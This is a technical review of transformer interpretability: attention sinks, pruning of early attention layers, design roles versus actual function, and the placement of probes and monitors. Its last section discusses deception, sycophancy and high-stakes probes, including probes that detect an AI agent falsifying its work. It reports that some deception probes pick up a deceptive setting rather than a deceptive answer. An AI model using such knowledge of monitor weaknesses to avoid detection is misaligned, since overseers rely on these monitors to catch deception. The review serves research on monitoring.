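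In longer runs, Softpick, which removed every sink, matched softmax at 340 million parameters but did worse at 1.8 billion, where it correctly predicted the last word of a passage 43.5% of the time, compared with 49.4% for softmax. Zuhri and colleagues used the same training settings for both, which may have favoured softmax. Gated models of similar and larger size improved, so the drop probably comes from Softpick itself and not from the absence of sinks.

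Nobody has yet published the same measurements for the longest texts that current models accept. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, discuss Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that accepts a million tokens. By their account, 24 of its 93 layers use gated attention over the whole text, and the other 69 keep a running state of fixed size. They trained models of about one million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768, but did not run Kimi K3 itself.

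At the training length, the gate lowered attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%. But the figure ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three runs of the ungated model, so Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. A gate can also replace a sink only after it has learned to close, and these gates stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the best model of Qiu and colleagues.

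Changing what the ungated model had to predict made a much clearer difference. When the training loss covered only the answer at the end of each sequence, attention to the first token was 4.9%, and the model found the answer 33.3% of the time, compared with 32.0% before. Both scores are only modestly above the 25% expected from picking at random among the four candidate answers in the sequence. Still, the same softmax design did about as well without a strong sink as with one.

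Rizwan and colleagues also argue that removing sinks won't make a model use all parts of a long text equally well. Their evidence for this is weak, because at 768 tokens the gated model found answers about equally well in the first and last quarters of the text (35.7% and 35.9%), while the ungated model did worse in the first quarter (20.6%) than in the last (35.8%). They plan to measure Kimi K3 itself at lengths up to a million tokens, and will consider its sink problem solved only if attention to the first token stays below 5% at every length.

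## Do models need attention in their early layers?

Whether a model needs early attention depends on the kind of input, the task and whether the model gets more training. Image models can often do without several early attention layers if they are trained further after the layers are removed. Language models usually do much worse without their first attention layer, but those trained from the start with another way of moving information between tokens can work without ordinary attention there.

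Researchers have studied three separate questions:

- Does a trained model still work after someone deletes its early attention?
- Does it work if it then gets more training?
- Does a model that never had early attention do as well?

Only deleting a layer without retraining tests what the trained model was using, and even this can exaggerate the layer's importance because it is a form of zero ablation. Retraining lets other layers take over the lost work, so a good result shows that the network can replace the layer, but not that the layer was unused. Training a separate network without the layer reveals even less about the original. *Primus* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for networks that outline structures in 3D medical scans, replacing their transformer blocks with steps that pass their input through unchanged. It interprets a small gap in performance as a sign that the convolutional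 layers can learn the same solution by themselves.

### Image models that get more training

The best-known result for image models comes from Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*. They worked with DeiT-B, a Vision Transformer with twelve layers, and estimated how much information each layer's output holds. Assuming that the numbers in the output follow normal distributions, its entropy is, up to a constant,

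$$H = \sum_j \log \sigma_j,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the $j$th number over a batch of images. The early attention layers had low entropy, and so did the feed-forward parts that follow them. Lin and colleagues reasoned that these feed-forward parts had spare capacity and could take over the work of the attention layers.

The entropy is weak evidence for this. Each output was measured after it was added to the residual stream, so the attention and feed-forward outputs share much of their content. Doubling every number in a vector would also raise the entropy without adding any information.

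The method masks each attention layer in turn, measures how much the entropy of the network's final layer changes, and selects the layer with the smallest effect for removal. It then repeats the search with that layer still masked. The first selection was layer 4, although layer 1 had the lowest entropy. The first five selections, in numerical order, were layers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7.

The selected layers then fade out during training. Each one's output, including the residual stream, becomes

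$$M \odot \text{Attn}(x) + (2 - M) \odot x,$$

where $M$ falls from 1 to 0 over 300 passes through the training images. At the end the attention is gone, and the feed-forward part receives $2x$. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after this training, compared with 81.8% for the full model.

| Attention layers removed | Selected by the method (%) | First layers in order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
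| 4 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| 6 | 81.5 | 79.8 |
| 7 | 81.0 | 77.6 |
| 9 | 76.3 | – |

After retraining, DeiT-B can therefore do without five of its twelve attention layers and lose no accuracy, while processing images 30% faster. The original model did use those layers, because masking them without retraining lowered accuracy to 67.3%. However, the drop in accuracy before retraining doesn't reliably predict how well the model will do afterward. Masking layers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 instead left accuracy at 70.5%, but retraining that version raised it to only 81.2%.

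The feed-forward parts process each patch separately, so they can't fully replace the missing attention. The seven remaining attention layers presumably now do all the mixing between patches, including what the other five used to do.

*Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution with results from a smaller model, DeiT-Small. Deleting a single attention layer lowered accuracy by less than 5% in most cases, but recovering the loss took long retraining. Su, Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding that many attention layers can be removed, since each further deletion weakens the network's ability to mix information between patches.

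### Image models without more training

Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, deleted one attention layer at a time from ViT-B, which has the same architecture as DeiT-B. Deleting the first one reduced accuracy far more than deleting any other except the last.

Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, tested larger deletions. They deleted the parts of a network that changed the direction of its vectors least. In DeiT-Base, the first attention layer changed the direction most, with a cosine similarity of 0.825 between input and output. This rule would delete that layer last, although Lin and colleagues removed it from the same kind of model with no loss in performance after retraining.

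The closest example of idle early attention is in the largest DINOv2 model. Viespoli and Nanni deleted ten of its 40 blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feed-forward part, and the model kept 98.4% of its ImageNet accuracy without retraining. According to their published similarities, nine of the ten were the third to eleventh blocks. The network evidently doesn't need the attention in those blocks for this task, at least when their feed-forward parts are also removed.

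Deleting only the attention from ten layers left 83.7% of the original accuracy. The rule chose the last ten layers, so this result doesn't show that early attention matters more by itself. The choice may also have been a poor one, because the similarity scores for single parts of this model are inconsistent. In the second block, the similarity is 0.977 across the whole block, but 0.593 across attention and 0.231 across the feed-forward part. If a block leaves a vector almost unchanged, the vector halfway through must resemble the start and the end about equally, so the scores for the two parts should be close. Deleting only the attention from the third to eleventh blocks would be a better test of whether early attention is idle.

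Training also makes a large difference. ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same architecture but were trained differently. After losing four blocks, ViT-Base reached 3.3% accuracy and DeiT-Base reached 72.2%. Even with a newly trained classifier, DINOv3 typically lost about 16 points across twelve image datasets when Viespoli and Nanni deleted the attention from its last four layers. They suggest that DINOv3 has little redundancy because it learned to imitate a much larger model.

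### Image models that never had early attention

*Less is More* (2021) describes an image model with four stages and no attention in the first two. The design is based partly on results from PVT-S, a similar model with attention in every stage. The early attention in PVT-S covers only a tiny area around each patch, and removing it lowers accuracy slightly. Simpler operations can combine nearby information without attention. For example, models of this kind merge neighbouring patches between stages.

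*Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) reports a different fixed pattern in another image model, SigLIP, whose first layer pays high attention to the same regions in almost every picture. In deeper layers, the regions vary between pictures. A fixed pattern may be easier to replace, but it doesn't mean the attention is unused, because the values at those regions still depend on the picture. Early attention can also be essential, as in the particle-physics classifier, where one of the two most important heads was in the first layer.

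### Language models rely more on the lower layers

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, found the opposite pattern in language models with six to seven billion parameters and 32 layers. Without retraining the models, they disturbed the vectors of all tokens except the current one. In one test, they replaced those vectors at a single layer with random vectors of the same length. When the models were asked to name capital cities, the replacement reduced accuracy to around chance at early layers but made little difference in roughly the top 30% of layers.

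They also copied the vector for "France" from one question into another that asked for the capital of Italy. Copying it in the lower layers changed the answer to "Paris". When it was copied in the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome", so the models had already read the necessary information from the country's name.

In some cases, the models could also skip attention altogether in their upper layers. When tested on capital cities, they could skip it in roughly the last quarter to third of their layers. On questions about a passage, Llama 2 7B could skip it only in about the last five layers, and Mistral 7B never fully matched its normal performance.

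Arithmetic was an exception. Skipping attention in the upper layers reduced a mathematical model to chance on single-digit sums, no matter which layer the skipping started from. The model did about as well as normal when its upper layers could still attend to earlier tokens, even though those tokens' vectors were left unchanged after the network's halfway point. Evidently, the upper layers had to attend to the numbers, but the numbers' vectors didn't need further processing.

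Studies that remove attention layers to save computation mostly find that removing the late ones does the least harm. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) removed a third of the attention layers from Llama 2 13B, starting with the last, and average performance fell by 1.8%. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites results in which removing eight attention layers lowered Mistral's average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight feed-forward parts lowered it to 53.4%. The method it uses tends to remove later attention layers first.

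*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) ranks all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B by order of removal. Layer 25 is removed first, and layers 4, 3, 2 and 1 are removed last. In the 70B version, layer 1 is again the last to be removed, but several other early layers are removed before some later ones. The first layer may therefore be a special case in large models.

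Kim and colleagues measured how much deleting only the first attention layer raises perplexity.

| Model | Intact | Without the first attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.39 | 34.37 |
| Code Llama 34B | 1.80 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 25.12 | 40.94 |

They didn't replace the layer's output with an average, so part of the damage may come from losing the constant part of that output. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the attention sink depends on processing in the first two layers, so deleting the first attention layer might disrupt it.

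### Early heads join pieces of words

Language models often receive a word as several tokens, and one job of early attention is to combine them. A token such as "or" means little without the tokens before it.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B reconstructs words from their pieces. They split words that the model normally receives as one token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". They compared the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the vector for the whole word. The model reconstructed "poor" well but "error" badly.

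Because both words end in the same piece, any difference at that piece must come from the piece before it. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, which made the final vector resemble "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap to a successful reconstruction, and three heads together accounted for 39%. Patches in the first layer had no effect, so joining the pieces doesn't explain why deleting the first attention layer is so harmful in this model.

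Attention brings over information about a word's first piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the second piece. When two words shared their first piece instead, copying the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its feed-forward output closed 53%.

The patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat". The result is therefore unlikely to reflect only the general importance of early attention.

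Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve language models they tested. Models that encode positions by rotating queries and keys, as Llama does, mostly finished these steps within one to five layers. Models that add a learned vector for each position needed five to ten. The experiments cover only words that also exist as a single token, so models may process rare words and names differently.

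GPT-2 may start combining word pieces in its first layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined the weights of that layer's attention heads without running the model on any text. Some heads tend to attend from a piece such as "iens" to "sap", which together form "sapiens". The weights show which tokens a head tends to attend to, but not whether later layers use the result.

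### Language models trained with something else in the early layers

Results from training new language models seem to conflict. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite earlier experiments in which transformers did better with more of their attention in the lower half and more of their feed-forward parts in the upper half. But *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that hybrids, which combine attention with layers that keep a running state, did best with attention in the middle and worst with attention only in the early layers. Hybrids with only early attention performed worse than models built from a single type of layer.

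The two results are compatible, because running-state layers also move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a plain transformer only attention can do this, so removing it from the early layers leaves each token isolated in those layers. In a hybrid, early running-state layers can still combine neighbouring tokens. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) found that hybrids with up to three billion parameters outperformed models made entirely of attention layers or entirely of running-state layers.

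Several large models already have no ordinary attention in their first three layers. Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.8-Next all repeat a pattern of three running-state layers followed by one attention layer.

Simpler kinds of attention can also be enough. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trained language models with 24 layers and 500 million parameters, replacing standard attention with simpler mechanisms in different sets of layers. With one of these mechanisms, a model that kept standard attention only in its last layer predicted text about as well as a model that used it in every layer.

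### The task can change the answer

The DeiT-B model that lost five attention layers matched the original at classification but sometimes did worse at segmentation, which means labelling the regions of a picture. When both were first trained on ImageNet, it scored 46.2 on segmentation and the full model scored 47.0. Lin and colleagues suggest that the full model learns more from ImageNet about how distant parts of a picture relate. Without that earlier training, the scores were 24.6 and 24.4, although the five attention layers were present at the start of training and faded out gradually.

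Language models that turn a text into a single vector for document search depend on attention more than models that write text, according to *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025). Models that use the last token's vector could no longer distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones after losing attention layers. Models that average all the tokens' vectors were less affected, probably because averaging doesn't require gathering the whole text at one position. Even in the search models, later attention layers were easier to remove than early ones.

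The finding that early attention goes unused therefore doesn't generalise to all models. An image model can often leave mixing between patches until later layers because a patch usually shows something recognisable by itself. A piece of a word often can't be interpreted without its neighbours, so a language model needs to combine tokens early, through attention or another mechanism.

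## Can a component be explained by the role its designer gave it?

A designer's account of a component is a useful hypothesis about what the component does, but it isn't evidence. The model's success supports that hypothesis only to the extent that the model would have failed if the component had done something else, and trained networks often have other ways to succeed.

Two of He and Wu's small language models had the same design and answered nearly every question, but only one used the message between modules as the designers had intended. Explaining the message by its intended role would have been wrong for the other model.

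### Where the reasoning fails

The training loss depends only on the network's output, so two ways of computing the same output have the same loss. The loss therefore does not favor the one the designer intended.

Skip connections provide some of these other routes. Lappe and Giese found, for example, that in the largest DINOv2 model the classification token's summary reaches the output mostly through the skip connection rather than through the last layer's attention.

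Shared weights make a component's role even less certain. Patches go through the same weights as the classification token, so a background patch can also collect information about the whole image.

### Purpose and contribution

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. The part has the function of doing X if it can do X in that system and a correct explanation of the system's ability relies partly on its doing X. The heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how blood carries oxygen around the body. The heart also makes noise, but the noise isn't part of that explanation. On this view, a designer's belief about a part can explain why the part is there, but not what it does. Cummins mentions complex computers as systems whose real and intended functions may differ. The definition also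 allows a part to have different functions relative to different abilities, so a token that does nothing for classification may still help outline objects.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are the best-known case of treating a design role as an explanation. Attention was meant to select the relevant words, so many researchers took the words with the largest weights to be the reasons for a model's output. The main dispute about this, in 2019, concerned recurrent networks that process a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a classifier uses that average to produce the output.

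Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random. Then they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ that differed as much as possible from the originals $\alpha$ but left the output $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01.$$

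Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two distributions and can't exceed 0.69. The search often came close to this limit. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. The search didn't get as close to the limit for positive cases in a task about diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words decide the answer.

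Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent part is responsible because it mixes information from different words before the attention step, so the vector at "was" may already contain information from "waste". When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of word importance rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 on film reviews.

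A weighted average can also stay the same when its weights change. If three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give 2. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the part of the weights that can't affect the average, which here leaves (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in both cases. Each average then has only one set of weights, but two different averages can still lead to the same answer.

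#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the trained parts that compute them and had searched for new weights separately for each text. Alternatives are easy to find when the weights can be chosen that freely. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

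In one of their own tests, they trained networks with equal attention weights on all words to see whether the tasks needed attention. In another, they gave a trained network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Task | Network, learned weights | Network, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, network's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
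|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| Newsgroup topics | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

Equal weights barely reduced performance on the two topic tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter left those tasks out of their later tests. On the other four tasks, the network's weights helped the simple model more than equal weights did.

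The adversary in the last column is a whole network, trained to match the original's outputs while using different attention weights. The simple model performed poorly with the adversary's weights on every task except anaemia. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that such networks exist by training one for each of the four tasks. Their attention weights differed substantially from the original's (an average JSD above 0.4), and their F1 scores were about as good.

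#### What each side established

Jain and Wallace showed that an attention map doesn't determine the output, so the map alone can't explain why a network gave its answer. Their result leaves open whether the weights are arbitrary, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights contain information about which words are useful for a task. But their test with the simple model, like a probe, shows only that another model can use this information, not that the original network's output depended on it.

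The trained adversaries provide the most relevant evidence on design roles. They had the same architecture as the original networks and gave nearly the same outputs, but their attention emphasised different words, so neither the design nor the output determined what attention did.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) used a more direct intervention, setting the largest attention weight to zero. This rarely changed the decision, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how such results led researchers to rely less on displaying attention and more on removing heads and measuring the effect.

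### The 2026 post-mortem

Transformers add a further problem because they have many attention layers. An attention map from a late layer labels each position with the word that entered there, but by then the vector there has taken in information from other positions. In *LLMs Explain't* (January 2026), Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues analyze their own failed attempt to use such maps to find heads that link a word to its category, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog".

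Researchers first compared each position's vector with the vector of its original word. By the middle layers, the cosine similarity had dropped substantially. They then shuffled the word vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The attention maps still looked linguistically structured, so a plausible map is poor evidence that a head has found a real relation between words.

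The post-mortem gives no numbers for either result, and both have other possible explanations. If the layers add a perpendicular vector three times as long as the original, the cosine similarity falls to 0.32 even though the original vector is still intact. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, also cite evidence that BERT partly loses the identity of its words in earlier layers and recreates it in later ones. Some heads attend by position, for instance to the previous token, so their attention maps should look orderly even when the words are shuffled. Abdelhalim and colleagues didn't test whether the output depended on any of the heads.

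In the other half of their study, they trained models to predict, from BERT's input word vectors, the properties that people had listed for 541 concepts. The score was 0.25, and it fell only to 0.23 when they replaced the correct categories with random ones. They conclude that good predictions don't prove that the vectors encode meaning. The small drop is weak support for this, because they left all the other properties intact. Shuffling all the properties lowered the score to 0.10.

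Earlier work had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a language model carry context forward. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head, which raised the attention the tokens received by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, seemed to get worse in a larger Llama model, and showed mixed effects in OPT. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. But the result shows only that extra attention doesn't help. The models may still need the attention they normally give these tokens, and raising the scores in every head could hide a benefit from raising them in only a few.

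### Why design roles are still worth stating

A component's design role is easy to state and leads to testable predictions. For example, if the classification token averages patch features, its output should hardly change when it can attend only to patches. This prediction holds in the small and base DINOv2 models.

The architecture also limits what a part can do. In a causal language model, the first token can't summarise the rest of the prompt. In a network with class-attention layers, the classification token can't influence the patches. These limits rule out some roles without any experiment, but they don't determine which of the remaining roles the part has.

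A part's history can also be evidence of its function. *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, a reply to Cummins, accepts his main point but objects that he goes too far in rejecting the relevance of history. For a neural network, the most informative history is usually the training loss. A component is more likely to play its designed role when the loss directly rewards it for doing so, as when an image model's loss applies to the classification token. BERT's training required much less of its [CLS] token, so the token's intended role as a summary was a weaker guide to what it did.

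### Roles that researchers assign

Researchers also assign a role when they name a head after its attention pattern, and that role needs the same tests. For example, Clark and colleagues found a head in BERT in which direct objects attend to their verbs. Calling it a "direct-object head" describes that pattern, but not what the head adds to the residual stream, whether later layers use that output, or what the head does for other words, which mostly attend to [SEP].

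Some studies left special tokens out of the analysis to make such patterns easier to see. Rogers and colleagues object that conclusions based only on attention between words are unwarranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. They also warn against treating attention maps as definitive evidence, partly because authors often choose the best-looking examples.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats any description of a component's role as a hypothesis until someone has validated it. The description can cover what activates the component or what effect this has, and ideally covers both. A name based on an attention pattern doesn't fully describe either. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes the field's standards for judging such explanations as ad hoc.

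Researchers now also ask AI agents to explain components. The instructions in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tell the agent not to assume any component's role in advance, to prefer hypotheses that a test could refute, and to run causal or behavioural tests before labelling the component. But the labels come from a fixed list, which may have no suitable entry for a component that does something unexpected.

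### Leaving first tokens out of sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also build assumptions about roles into the tools they use to study networks. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's vectors as combinations of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The autoencoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, were trained without vectors from start markers, end markers or padding.

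There is a practical reason to leave out very long vectors. An autoencoder typically scores how well a vector $x$ matches a dictionary direction $d$ by

$$d \cdot x = \lVert d \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If $d$ has length 1, a vector of length 1,000 with a cosine of only 0.1 scores 100, while a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 9. *Size Doesn't Matter* points out that when tokens compete for a limited number of active features, the long vectors take many of them whatever their content. The network itself normalises vectors before using them, so it ignores most of this difference in length.

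Leaving out a causal model's start marker loses no information about the prompt. Sun and colleagues found that even first tokens that vary become nearly constant after normalisation. Leaving out an end marker may lose some information, because it can attend to the whole text before it. Excluding tokens by name also misses sinks that form elsewhere, such as at a full stop.

Filtering out long vectors catches sinks at any position, but it can also remove tokens that store something useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a filter that drops any training vector more than ten times the median length, after centring. Its results for GPT-2 suggest that long vectors also distort the evaluation. One autoencoder, scored on all tokens, left 0.4% of the total variance unexplained. Another, trained with the filter and scored only on tokens below the cutoff, left 9.3%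 unexplained. On the paper's separate measure for content, the two scored almost the same, at 13.8% and 13.4%.

Either kind of exclusion is reasonable for studying ordinary text. But the resulting dictionary was never fitted to the excluded tokens, so failing to find meaningful features on them is not evidence that those tokens have no role.

### What a role claim should report

A well-supported claim about a component's role should report:

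- **The scope:** the model, the layers and the task, along with any tokens that the analysis left out.
- **The cause and the effect:** what makes the component active or determines its content, and which later parts or outputs change as a result.
- **The intervention:** what the experimenter replaced or copied, with what, and how the effect compares with the same change to a random component.
- **The alternatives:** at least one other role that the component could have, and a test for which the two roles predict different results.
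- **The backups:** whether other parts can do the same job. Cummins notes that the left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, even though a person with a healthy right kidney can live without it. A component that the network can do without may likewise still be doing work.

"Registers store global information" isn't a role claim, because it doesn't specify what uses the information. The replacement tests support the narrower claim that the small DINOv3 model, with its weights frozen, can classify images without the image-specific information in its registers. They don't show whether the model needs the registers at all.

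## Where should a probe or monitor read?

A monitor works best when it reads tokens that come after the evidence and pools them in a way that suits how the evidence is spread through the input. Its designer chooses which tokens to read, which layer to read them at, and how to pool them into one score. All three choices depend on what the monitor is for.

### Detecting a property or tracking the output

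Some monitors only have to detect a property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. They can use any information a probe can read, because the request is harmful whether or not the model uses that information. Other monitors have to track what drives the output, such as whether a model is about to lie, so they need information that later layers act on. A probe can sometimes read information that later layers don't use. In Huang and Chang's counting network, probes could read the count from the classification token several layers earlier than the first layer where patching that token changed the answer.

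Misuse monitors usually have the first aim and deception monitors the second, but a deception probe can score well without achieving the second. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes probes for detecting falsification by an AI agent. The experimenters fed text records of Gemini's tasks to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's vectors, reaching an AUC of 0.979. Those vectors can't have caused anything Gemini did, so the probe detected signs of falsification in the text.

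A probe can also read the input correctly without predicting the model's output. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked the small model Llama-3.2-1B to count ten repetitions of "apple", and it answered 8. Linear probes on the last token predicted the correct count almost perfectly at every layer after the input vectors. The wrong answer appeared in the feed-forward part of layer 14 of 16, and zeroing that part changed the answer. The probes may have read the prompt's length instead of a count, since longer lists made longer prompts, but in either case they did not predict the model's answer.

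The difference matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where a property that correlated with the target in training may no longer do so. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B using a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). A system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the reply begins with a true fact with its last five words removed. The probe reads only the reply, which is identical in both cases.

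Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on a new test that also used identical replies and changed only the system prompt. On a second test, in which the honest and deceptive replies differed, the best probe scored 0.706. The probes may have learned to detect a deceptive setting more than a deceptive answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' own probe, on a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.964 on the second test, so the training design doesn't always produce this weakness.

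Fine-tuning optimizes only the model's output, so it can leave a property readable at the probe's position while the output comes to depend on something else. Testing the probe on labelled examples might not reveal the change. A monitor meant to track the output therefore needs a new causal test after fine-tuning.

#### The best direction for detecting is not the best for changing

It might seem safer to build every monitor from directions that are known to change the output, but this can cost accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

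$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, such as true and false answers, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the vectors vary within a class. The direction is $\Delta\mu$ when $\lambda$ is large, while a small $\lambda$ reduces the weight on vector components that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the class.

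Suppose the property raises two numbers in the vector by 1 each, but the first has a variance of 9 within each class and the second has a variance of 1. The best detector gives the second number nine times as much weight as the first, even though the property changes both equally.

Sadeghi and Becker used each direction both as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the model's vectors to change its behaviour. They compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models, and directions closer to $\Delta\mu$ worked better for steering.

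A weak effect from steering along a probe's direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the position where the probe reads. Replacing or patching the whole vector at that position is a better test.

### Choosing the layer

The best layer for detecting a behaviour can come well after the best layers for influencing it. Bajwa and Poesio chose the detection layer separately from the influencing layers in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

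| Behaviour | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) | 19 | 6–10 |

One possible reason is that, by the upper layers, later tokens have already copied the information they use from the text, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found for simple questions. A property can then remain readable at its old position even though changes there no longer affect the output. But Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers by how much steering changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. When the model wrote its own replies to new kinds of prompts, steering for deception or high stakes hardly changed them. The table's last column therefore reflects the model's judgements more than its behaviour.

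For detection alone, the exact layer often matters little. In the deception data, the AUC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance at about 44% of the depth, and its average AUC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. Each candidate layer needs its own trained probe, because the logit lens can miss information in another format, as it did in the particle classifier.

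### Image models: choose by task

The best position in an image model depends on whether the property belongs to the whole picture or to one part of it.

| What the monitor has to detect | Where to read | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The category of the picture | The final classification token, the patch average, or both | Both summarise the whole picture |
| A small object | Each patch separately, then the highest score | In an average of 256 patches, an object that covers two gets less than 1% of the weight |
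| Local detail or location | Ordinary patches | High-norm patches often lose their own content |
| What drives a classifier's answer | The vector that the classifier receives | Earlier or unused positions may not affect the answer |

Registers are rarely the best place to read. In DINOv2, they added almost nothing beyond what the classification token and the patch average provided. A probe on the registers of the small DINOv3 model could detect the category but would not track what the model's output depends on.

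Leaving out high-norm patches helps with local detail in some models, such as the largest DINOv2. But in Swin, a transformer that attends within shifting windows, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reports that high-norm patches gave slightly better results than ordinary ones for both pixels and categories. In PVT, a probe located every high-norm token correctly, as would be expected if they always occur in the same place. If they do, dropping them could leave a blind spot there, so it's worth checking where they occur before dropping them.

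### Language models: pool where the evidence is

Let $x_j$ be the vector at token $j$ and $s_j = w \cdot x_j$ the probe's score there. The four common ways to get one score from $N$ tokens are

$$\text{last} = s_N, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j, \qquad \text{attention} = \sum_j \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot x_m}}\, s_j.$$

In attention pooling, training also sets the query $q$, which determines how much each token counts. The last token's vector can draw on the whole text but may not keep all of it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each token's vector compresses and filters what came before, so pooling can recover information that no single position retains.

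In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six pooling methods for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on artificial prompts to detect conversations in which the model's actions could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They then tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and chatbot conversations. Learned attention, the plain average and an average weighted by the probe's scores did best, while the last token consistently did poorly. They suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation.

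Bajwa and Poesio found the same order on the smaller Llama model. On one of the same datasets, the averaging and attention probes scored 0.737 to 0.774, and the two last-token probes scored about 0.687. The order reversed on the sycophancy dataset. Its replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, which either repeated the user's mistake or corrected it. A last-token probe did best, with an AUC of 0.879 on new questions, and the averages did worst because they mixed that word with many uninformative ones.

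Other comparisons also give different winners:

- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token was best for environmental topics, and the maximum was best for the other two.
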